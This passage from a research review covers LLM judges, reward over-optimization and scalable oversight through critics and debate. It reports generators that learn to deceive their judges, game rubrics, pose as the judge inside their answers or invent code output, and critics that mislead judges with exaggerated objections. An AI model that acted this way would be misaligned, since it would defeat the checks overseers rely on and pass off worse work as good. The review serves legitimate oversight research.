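Training on this average alone would cause a problem. If the right rating were 4.5, the judge could reach it by giving 0 and 9 a probability of one half each, although both digits are far off. The researchers therefore trained the probabilities to match a bell curve around the expert's rating *r*:

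target *q*(*d*) ∝ exp(−(*d* − *r*)² / 2σ²),

loss = −Σ *q*(*d*) · log *p*(*d*).

Here σ sets the width of the curve. The judge's penalty is small for a digit next to the expert's rating and large for a distant one, which makes sense because the experts' own ratings are uncertain.

The trained judge did better than the original model on all five test sets. After three passes through the training data, it closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, which reasoned at length and rated each critique three times. The researchers also tried a longer run of 12 passes, with fewer critiques, on one of the test sets. The table uses the same measure of ranking error as the 2025 LMCA test, so lower is better.

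| Test critiques | Before training | 3 passes (343 critiques) | 12 passes (262 critiques) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer, 12-pass training run cut the error by about half, but this result comes from a single test set. Letting the untrained model reason before rating helped much less, reducing its error from 0.108 to 0.100 in a separate small test.

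Most of the improvement came from recognizing weak critiques, especially ones written by language models. The judge could have done this by learning to distrust a certain style, so the researchers also tested it on reworded critiques, where it kept its advantage over the original model. After three passes, its ratings of the Mandarin translations were less reliable, and on two of the five test sets they were worse than before training. The longer run suggests this was partly because training had stopped too early.

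These checks make it unlikely that the judge only memorized certain wording. It may still rely on cues that rewording doesn't change, such as the number of separate points in a critique. But the judge can't have improved just by becoming stricter, because lowering every rating by the same amount wouldn't change their order.

The researchers conclude that models have more ability in conceptual reasoning than they normally use. This seems right, because 262 critiques are far too few to teach a model philosophy or decision theory. But the judge may have learned how heavily these experts penalize a flaw rather than how to find flaws it used to miss. Ratings from experts who had no part in LMCA would help separate these explanations.

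### Imitating verdicts or reasoning toward them

The conceptual judge learned by supervised training, which adjusts a model to reproduce given ratings. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervised training works less well when a verdict takes more reasoning. The team trained its judges on data from a set of 100,000 pairs of answers scored by GPT-4. They tested the judges on about 1,000 pairs labeled by people, in five categories of everyday requests such as office work and entertainment.

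Supervised training raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score from 59.8 to 68.0, but the gain tended to be smaller in categories where more of the comparisons required reasoning. Chen, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, which brought the score to 75.1. The judge wrote out its reasoning and scored both answers from 1 to 10, and most of its reward came from ranking them in the same order as GPT-4. The advantage over supervised training was larger in the categories that required more reasoning.

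Five categories are very few for finding a trend, and chance could easily have produced the loose relationship for supervised training (*R*² = 0.53, where 1 is a perfect fit). The relationship for reinforcement learning is much tighter (*R*² = 0.95). But the reward may not be the main reason for the improvement, since the judge also had to reason in writing before it gave its scores.

The conceptual judge shows that supervised training can work on reasoning. It learned from a few hundred ratings to assess arguments about ethics and decision theory, and it gave its ratings without writing any reasoning. It was also a newer model with almost four times as many parameters, so it was probably more capable to begin with. Chen, Hu and colleagues didn't include mathematics, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap between mathematics and other subjects reinforcement learning would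 close.

### Facts that a judge doesn't know

A judge can follow an argument perfectly and still miss a false premise. To study how models learn facts, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre invented 150 of them for *The Future of Facts* (2026), such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. During training, they asked the models to supply the missing answer and to say whether a proposed answer was right.

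The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. With very little exposure to a fact, a model can do neither. With more exposure it can verify the fact but not recall it, and with enough exposure it can usually do both.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what these models had seen in training, so they compared share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which people write about to different extents. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%.

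Comparing 84% with 50% exaggerates the difference, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never when the model has to supply a score. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't recognize a result, 84% accuracy means it recognizes 68% of the results, still well above 50%.

Judges can therefore sometimes check facts that they couldn't have supplied themselves, so a judge isn't always limited by the quality of its own answers. This applies only to facts mentioned moderately often, because the judge has to guess about rarely mentioned ones. Reasoning for longer didn't close the gap between recognizing and recalling facts, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

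This may be why o3-mini did worse on JudgeBench's knowledge questions than on mathematics, even though it reasons at length. Practice at judging can teach a model to look for unsupported steps, but it probably can't teach it an accounting rule it has hardly seen. For that, the judge needs more text about accounting or a way to look up the rule.

Facts that change cause a different problem. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models started giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder version with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in a neighboring week than a random song from the top ten. A judge might accept a legal argument based on a repealed law, even if it would cite the current law in its own answer. Training data could reduce such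 errors by stating both the new law and that the old one no longer applies.

### Where would the correct labels come from?

Training could probably improve judges a lot in subjects where questions have answer keys, as it did for VersaPRM in law. The key is important even when a language model writes the labels. Llama 3.1 70B labeled VersaPRM's training data by marking the first bad step in each solution. Its prompt included the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps. Zeng and colleagues checked 30 solutions that it had marked as fully correct and agreed with 83% of the labels. Without the correct answer and the definitions, agreement on the same solutions fell to 7%, so the model must have marked errors in nearly all of them. Zeng and colleagues removed both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

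Even with the answer key, only about three quarters of VersaPRM's labels were right. A judge can learn from imperfect labels if the errors are fairly random. JudgeLRM learned from GPT-4's scores but agreed with people 78% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But if the labels are consistently wrong, the judge will learn the mistake. Labels based on an answer key have a consistent flaw, because the key doesn't assess the argument.

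For disputed questions, people have to provide the labels. The conceptual judge needed surprisingly few ratings, so the cost of collecting them may not be the main obstacle. But training on ratings can only make a judge agree more closely with the raters, so the judge would also learn any mistakes the raters share.

None of these experiments tested whether training narrows the gap between mathematics and other subjects on ReasoningJudgeBench. The closest evidence comes from the J4R judge, which was trained on mathematics and logical reading and improved most on mathematics. More training of that kind could improve judges in every subject and still widen the gap.

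## What happens when a model is trained to please a judge?

A judge that does well on a fixed test can still be a bad source of reward, because nobody wrote the test answers to fool it. Training rewards the generator for any answer the judge accepts, including wrong ones, so those wrong answers become more common, as they did in Zhou's self-play study.

Suppose a judge accepts only 10 of 1,000 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 1%, and all 10 have an unusually confident tone. If the generator learns to write every answer in that tone, the rate will climb toward 100%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

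### Random errors and repeatable ones

Random errors do much less damage, because the generator can't learn to cause them. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of how they look, a correct answer earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.3. Training therefore still pushes the generator toward correct answers, only more slowly.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes training under random errors using the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0.6 in this example. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that learning slows when this difference is positive, stalls when it is zero and goes backward when it is negative. In one of those studies, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right.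 Some models tolerate much less error, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, and deliberately put errors into the program that checked the answers to compare the effects of random and repeatable errors. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Wrongly rejecting correct answers also did little lasting harm. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

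Wrongly accepting answers was worse. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy reached about 86% with a correct checker. It reached only 64% when the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and fell below 1% when the word was "python". A model can write "Certainly" and still solve the problem, but the reward for "python" taught it to write code and make up the code's output.

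The checkers' error rates at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. One checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct value, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, probably because it taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

A generator can exploit an error only if it sometimes produces an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine two rates:

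rewards per step = answers per step × share of answers with the flaw × chance that the judge accepts the flaw.

With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge misses 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A flaw that the judge always misses but that appears in only one answer in 10,000 is rewarded about once every 39 steps.

The generator learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and each time it began with the flaw for which this product was highest. In only 6 of those 12 runs was that also the flaw the judge accepted most often. The flaws were rare in the generator's natural output, so Lyu and colleagues planted them beforehand. Without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which flaw a generator exploits first than of how often exploitation happens.

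A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test can still be exploited more often during training, as two of the judges in this study show. One had an accuracy of 97.9% and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, the generator learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. Both judges were given the reference answer, which evidently didn't prevent the exploitation.

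The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. Rewards are measured against the group average, so a reward counts for more when few answers receive one. A wrongly accepted answer scores about 2.5 relative to its group if it is the only one of eight to receive a reward, but about 0.5 if six of the eight do.

### What an imperfect judge is worth

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, use a simple model to estimate how much an imperfect judge helps. A generator writes *N* answers, and the judge picks the one with the highest score. Let *G* be an answer's true quality and *P* the judge's score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If *G* and *P* are jointly normal, then

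*G* = ρ · *P* + √(1 − ρ²) · *Z*,

where *Z* is the part of quality that the judge's score doesn't capture. Picking the answer with the highest *P* neither raises nor lowers *Z* on average, so

expected quality of the chosen answer = ρ · (expected highest score among *N* answers).

A perfect judge has a ρ of 1. An imperfect judge therefore delivers a fraction ρ of the perfect judge's gain.

For example, suppose a model's essays deserve 60 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and it writes 100 of them. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so a perfect judge would pick an essay worth about 85. A judge with a ρ of 0.5 would pick one worth 72.5 on average, which is half the gain. To match a perfect judge's pick from 10 essays, the weaker judge would have to choose from about 570.

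The model assumes that all answers come from the same distribution and that the judge's errors are equally harmless at every score. Neither assumption holds once the generator adapts. Training shifts the generator toward answers with a high *P*, and the easiest way to raise *P* may be to add something that the judge rewards but that doesn't improve the answer. High-scoring answers then tend to have a low *Z*, and the ρ measured before training no longer applies.

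The model can be far off even without training. In a test on small computer programs, Reddy M and Karmakar used a simple statistical scorer with a ρ of about 0.5. When it chose from 4,096 programs, its picks were only 32% as good as the best available. The results for LLM judges were off in the other direction. Their ρ was only about 0.12, but their picks from 32 programs were 74% as good as the best. This comparison makes the judges look better than they are, because it measures the quality of the picks rather than the gain over a random choice, and many of the programs were good to begin with.

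### Why true quality can fall

In the selection model, more selection always helps, although by less and less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already found that it can do harm. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. As they optimized a generator against a small model, that model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. This is reward over-optimization. When they picked the best of *N* answers, the large model's score followed

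*R* = *d* · (α − β · *d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the generator's usual output, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more training data generally led to better results.

Gao and colleagues point out that simple noise can't explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher scores are always better on average. Some of the errors must therefore follow a different pattern, for example by being concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

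Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement also depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. It grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is a limit on how far the generator may move from its starting point. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but it applies to reward models trained on comparisons and may not hold for a prompted LLM judge.

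Reddy M and Karmakar observed the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to write programs. The reward came from a simple scorer trained on 1,600 programs and then kept fixed. The average score it gave rose from 0.44 to 0.62, while the score from running the tests reached 0.62 and then fell to 0.06. When they regularly updated the scorer with test results for 10% of the new programs, the final test score was 0.40. When they used an LLM judge's opinions instead of test results for the updates, it was 0.29. These figures come from one run per setup.

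### Judges that reason

Reasoning before giving a score might make a judge harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general requests, most of which have no answer key. The study treated scores from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as correct. That model scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores, either immediately or after reasoning. These smaller judges then supplied the reward for training three generators, and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained generators' answers.

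Judges that didn't reason failed at every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The generators earned nearly perfect scores from these judges, while the scores they received from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Using a larger judge delayed this but didn't prevent it.

Generators trained with the main reasoning judges received rising scores from gpt-oss-120b throughout training. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers of the most successful generator, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing what users asked. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times, but it still failed to detect the strategy.

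The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, this generator beat the baseline model in about 90% of GPT-4.1's comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The other two generators did much worse on this benchmark, so not every model trained this way may learn to deceive.

The fixed test did not predict any of this. The table shows how closely five of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b, and how gpt-oss-120b's scores changed when each judge supplied the reward. Agreement is measured on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

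| Judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement led to low scores, and the one with the lowest agreement led to high scores. The high scores were misleading because the generator earned them at least partly through deception. The 4B judge and the main 8B reasoning judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, while the 8B judge trained only by reinforcement learning had not. One possible explanation is that the first two judges also picked up gpt-oss-120b's blind spots, so a generator that learned to fool them could also fool gpt-oss-120b.

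### The judge's ability or the gap between the models?

If exploitation depends on how much stronger the judge is than the generator, supervision should get harder as generators improve. If it depends on the judge's own ability, a good enough judge might be safe with generators of many sizes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities with 12 pairings of judge and generator on GSM8K. The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and received the problem and the solution but no reference answer.

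The table shows five of the pairings, and the last two rows show the results when an answer key supplied the reward instead. All figures are percentages on 200 problems not used in training.

| Source of reward | Generator | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 150 steps | Accepted before | Accepted after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 33 | 9 | 68 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 33 | 25 | 57 | 91 |
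| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 33 | 33 | 47 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 61 | 61 | 66 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 33 | 30 | 60 | 88 |
| Answer key | 0.5B | 33 | 32 | – | – |
| Answer key | 1.5B | 61 | 65 | – | – |

After training, the judges accepted more answers in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded this, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. The judges seem to have limited the 1.5B generator's progress, because training with the answer key raised its accuracy by about 5 points in a larger test. The 0.5B generator didn't clearly improve even with the answer key, so its lack of progress may have had another cause.

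Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary solutions. In one that the 7B judge accepted, the generator correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang chose two of the pairings in advance to test the effect of the size gap between judge and generator. The 3B judge was about six times as large as its 0.5B generator, and the 7B judge about five times as large as its 1.5B generator. The 3B judge reached Wang's main threshold for being fooled after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. If the size gap were what mattered, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long. A second comparison of this kind gave a result in the same direction.

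Across all 12 pairings, better judges tended to be fooled less thoroughly. Before training, Wang measured each judge's ability by how often it scored a correct answer above a wrong one. This ability had a rank correlation of −0.69 with how thoroughly the generator eventually fooled the judge, while the gap had a correlation of −0.30. But with 12 pairings, the difference between these correlations could be due to chance.

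The evidence therefore favors the judge's ability, but only for judges at least as strong as the generator. The one judge smaller than its generator could solve the problems about as well as the generator could, so Wang couldn't test a weaker judge, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight. Wang cites a study that tested debate as a remedy and did use a judge weaker than the generator. In that study, the exploitation happened faster when the judge was made even weaker.

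Wang's correlation can be reconciled with the results of Lyu and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, in which a better score on a fixed test offered no protection. Wang's judges ranged from poor to fairly good, while the trained judges in the other two studies all scored well. A fixed test can probably rule out bad judges but not identify the safest of the good ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that fits this reading, in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a generator worse and judges with 92% or more improved it.

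### When no answer key exists

In mathematics, researchers can see the judge's score rise while accuracy falls. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, a small judge was given the true answers to GSM8K problems. Its scores rose sharply, but accuracy on test problems peaked early. Researchers who track accuracy can stop training at that point.

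*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains what is missing in open-ended tasks by splitting a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Nobody can observe true quality directly in these tasks. A rising score may mean that the answers are improving or that the generator has learned to exploit the judge's bias, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

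In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a rubric. At regular intervals, a panel of three stronger judges from different companies rechecked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to count as met. In medicine, the share that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65%. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising and did not reveal the problem.

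With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But a better judge couldn't correct the rubric's flaws. Gupta and Joshi report that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78% of prompts. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, less relevant and less concise. If Mahmoud and colleagues had used only judges with the rubric, the training would have looked like a success.

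The panel consisted of language models too, so it could reveal only the errors that its members didn't share with the training judge. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the stronger model was fooled as well, and people discovered the deception only by reading the answers. It was obvious to anyone who read them, but a subtly bad argument about ethics or economics would be much harder to notice.

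In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a generator's accuracy on mathematics eventually collapsed while its reward kept rising, but giving the judge the correct answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented this. The same fix isn't available for disputed questions, which have no correct answers to give. Experts can rate arguments instead, but ratings collected before training don't cover the new kinds of argument that a generator learns to write, so the experts would have to keep rating arguments during training.

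## Can explanations, critics or debate help a weaker judge?

Experts can't keep rating every new kind of argument a generator learns to write, so researchers have tried to make weaker judges more reliable. The generator can explain its answer, a second model can criticize it, or two models can debate it in front of the judge. Criticism has worked best so far. On code and logic puzzles, one critique from a stronger model can make a judge much better at rejecting wrong answers, and training with a critic has reduced reward hacking in mathematics. Explanations help less because they can also make wrong answers more convincing. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers.

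### Explanations that hide errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether a model's explanations help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether raters judged it correctly without the explanation. Then they calculated

balanced verifiability = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4,

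where each *v* is the share of correct verdicts in one group when raters also read the explanation. As with balanced accuracy, random verdicts score 0.5, and so does accepting every answer.

Three small LLM judges, including GPT-4.1-mini, rated models' answers to mathematics problems and factual questions. More accurate models didn't write more useful explanations. Training raised the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3.1, by 56 points on GSM8K, but hardly changed how verifiable its answers were. Preference training seems to have made its mistakes harder to spot. When the judges had accepted a wrong answer without seeing its explanation, reading the explanation led them to reject it 72% of the time before preference training and 60% after it.

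Across seven models, the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest verifiability, both in mathematics and on factual questions. Their explanations may not be the only cause, because a strong model makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where errors are difficult to see however the model explains its answer.

Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 undergraduates on 40 solutions to competition problems. Explanations didn't help the students, who were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the explanation. LLM judges that had to answer immediately improved from 55% to 85% with the explanation. But the 55% is low partly because the researchers chose the solutions so that immediate verdicts would be wrong on about half of them. The same judges reached 85% without the explanation when they could reason first.

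Adding new information to the explanations helped, but rewording them or adding statements of confidence didn't. In mathematics, the model got this information by comparing its solution with its other attempts at the problem, and it rewrote the explanation to reflect any inconsistencies. For factual questions, it needed the results of an outside fact-check. This also makes mathematics easier to supervise, since a model can produce useful evidence about a calculation just by repeating it.

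### Debates about hidden and visible evidence

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate on questions that people can't judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so honesty becomes the best strategy.

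*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the change, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value. The two models trace the function step by step, narrowing their disagreement first to how a library behaves and then to which version of the library is in use. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

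Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which only one model argues for an answer and the judge can sometimes question it. In many studies, the researchers assigned the consultant an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. Judges are less accurate under this kind of consultancy than under debate, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). But this comparison unfairly favors debate, because a capable model would often defend the right answer if it could choose which one to defend, as it does in open consultancy.

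Early results depended on what the judge could see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debate worked better than consultancy, and more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. But the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story, so the debaters probably helped mainly by finding the relevant passages.

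Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, such as mathematics and logic. Weaker judges did little or no better on these tasks with a debate than when they answered the questions alone. But when a model could choose which answer to defend, the judge was less likely to accept a wrong choice if a second model argued against it (debate) than if the first model argued alone (open consultancy).

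In scalable oversight, a judge may lack the time to read a million lines of code, in which case it helps if somebody points to the right line. A judge may also read a whole proof and be unable to follow it, and then it needs help with the reasoning.

### What one critique adds

In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people who saw eight critiques of a summary by a language model found 50% more flaws in the summary than people who saw none. For summaries that people had written to be subtly misleading, the critiques raised the share of readers who spotted the intended flaw from 27% to 45%.

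The models could also detect that some of their own answers were flawed without being able to describe the flaws, and this gap didn't seem to shrink in larger models. A critic may therefore detect a wrong answer and still fail to give the judge a usable reason.

Elasky and colleagues tested critics on tasks where the judge could see everything. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem. A copy of it, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and explained why, and they exchanged two rounds of arguments. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

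The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100 from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the team's updated account.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
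| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

In the first three pairings, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. The share of wrong answers the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct answers as before. In the other two pairings, debate made no clear difference.

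Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, later rounds of argument changed at most 6% of verdicts. Unlike the critic, a second consultant that solved the problem independently and defended its own answer made no clear difference to the Qwen3.5-35B judge, and it made Qwen3-4B worse.

The size of the gain is less certain than it looks in the table. The judge's prompt included an instruction to be suspicious of the proposer's defense, which seems to have made Qwen3.5-35B reject correct answers under consultancy. With a simpler prompt, its gain from debate fell from 14 points to 7. When the larger Qwen3.5-122B was the judge, the gain was 3 points with the original prompt and 2 with the simpler one, and the 2-point gain could be due to chance. Debate scores hardly changed across these tests, so the critic mostly made up for weaknesses in the judge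 or its prompt.

### When is a critic useful?

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust.

To meet the first condition, a critic must do more than check answers better than it produces them. All the models could do that, as Wei's "asymmetry of verification" would suggest, including those in the two pairings where debate failed. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, so it could give the judge little help.

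For the second condition, the team reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the three successful pairings, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the transcripts with a critic. By contrast, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the transcripts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% of those with one, where it tended to summarize what the critic had said.

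Since both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, the results can't show whether both are necessary. Some evidence also suggests that the successful judges relied on the critic more than the transcripts indicate. Their scores were within 3 points of the critic's own, so using the critic's verdicts directly would have worked about as well. Qwen3.5-35B's recall (the share of cases it labeled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Critics make more mistakes on hard questions, which explains some of the drop. The review covered only correct verdicts, so it doesn't show how often a judge accepted a critic's mistake.

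These critics had no reason to mislead anyone and were free to agree with the proposer. One commenter on the results objected that the setup is closer to a grader with extra scaffolding than to adversarial debate. A judge that mostly copies honest critics would probably also copy critics that tried to mislead it.

The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favor debate, because consultancy makes judges agree with the proposer more often. The team recalculated the results as balanced accuracy and still found gains of 13 to 14 points in the three successful pairings.

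The results on mathematics were less favorable. As a judge, gpt-oss-20B scored 75.0 when it saw only the solution, 74.6 with debate and 68.2 with consultancy. Debate beat consultancy only because the consultant's defense made the judge worse. A critique did help Qwen3.5-35B, raising its score from 64.1 with the solution alone to 70.9. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, scored 62.5 with or without a critique.

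These mathematics scores are doubtful because the answer key covers only the final answer. In one debate, the proposer got the right number by assuming without proof that a certain sequence was the best possible, and the critic did not object. A critic that correctly objected to the reasoning would have been scored as wrong. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their original paper for this reason.

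### Factual claims outside mathematics and code

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate on little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had a commercial market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

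Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Debate corrected false beliefs, and the improvement is hard to explain by chance. But it didn't make people reliable judges. The percentages imply that only 92 people judged these debates, so 58% isn't clearly better than guessing.

Results for LLM judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Debate didn't significantly improve any of the three small open models. The stronger models had less to gain because they could already answer most of the questions.

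Letting judges discuss the debate with each other didn't reliably help either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. SLMJury also found that debate among small judges lowered accuracy. But panels of seven judges from five models improved, from 58% to 64%.

Weak judges may do better with a cooperative format than with debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step and tried to reach a shared answer. For the weakest judge, this beat debate by 6 points on average, but for two stronger judges it was 3 to 4 points worse. The weak judge may find it easier to follow an agreed line of reasoning than to decide between two skillful opponents. However, two models that share a mistake could agree on the wrong answer.

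### Training with a critic

Fixed tests can't show whether a critic protects a judge from a generator that is learning to fool it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which a language model supplies the reward.) The researchers used an answer key to measure the results, but not in the debate training.

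The model learned both to solve problems and to criticize solutions. The judge read a solution and a short critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If a share *r* of the votes favored the solution,

generator's reward = *r*,

critic's reward = 1 − *r*.

Without a critic, the generator learned to exploit the judge by writing comments in which it posed as the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written checks shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

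With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more valuable than the small 2-point gain, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but the critic still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues think training a critic will lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the critic. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the generator became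 more accurate but the critic misled the judge with false objections.

In a post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) argue that a dishonest critic can be acceptable. Developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer, so the criticism only needs to make that answer better. But they worry that a word limit could prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

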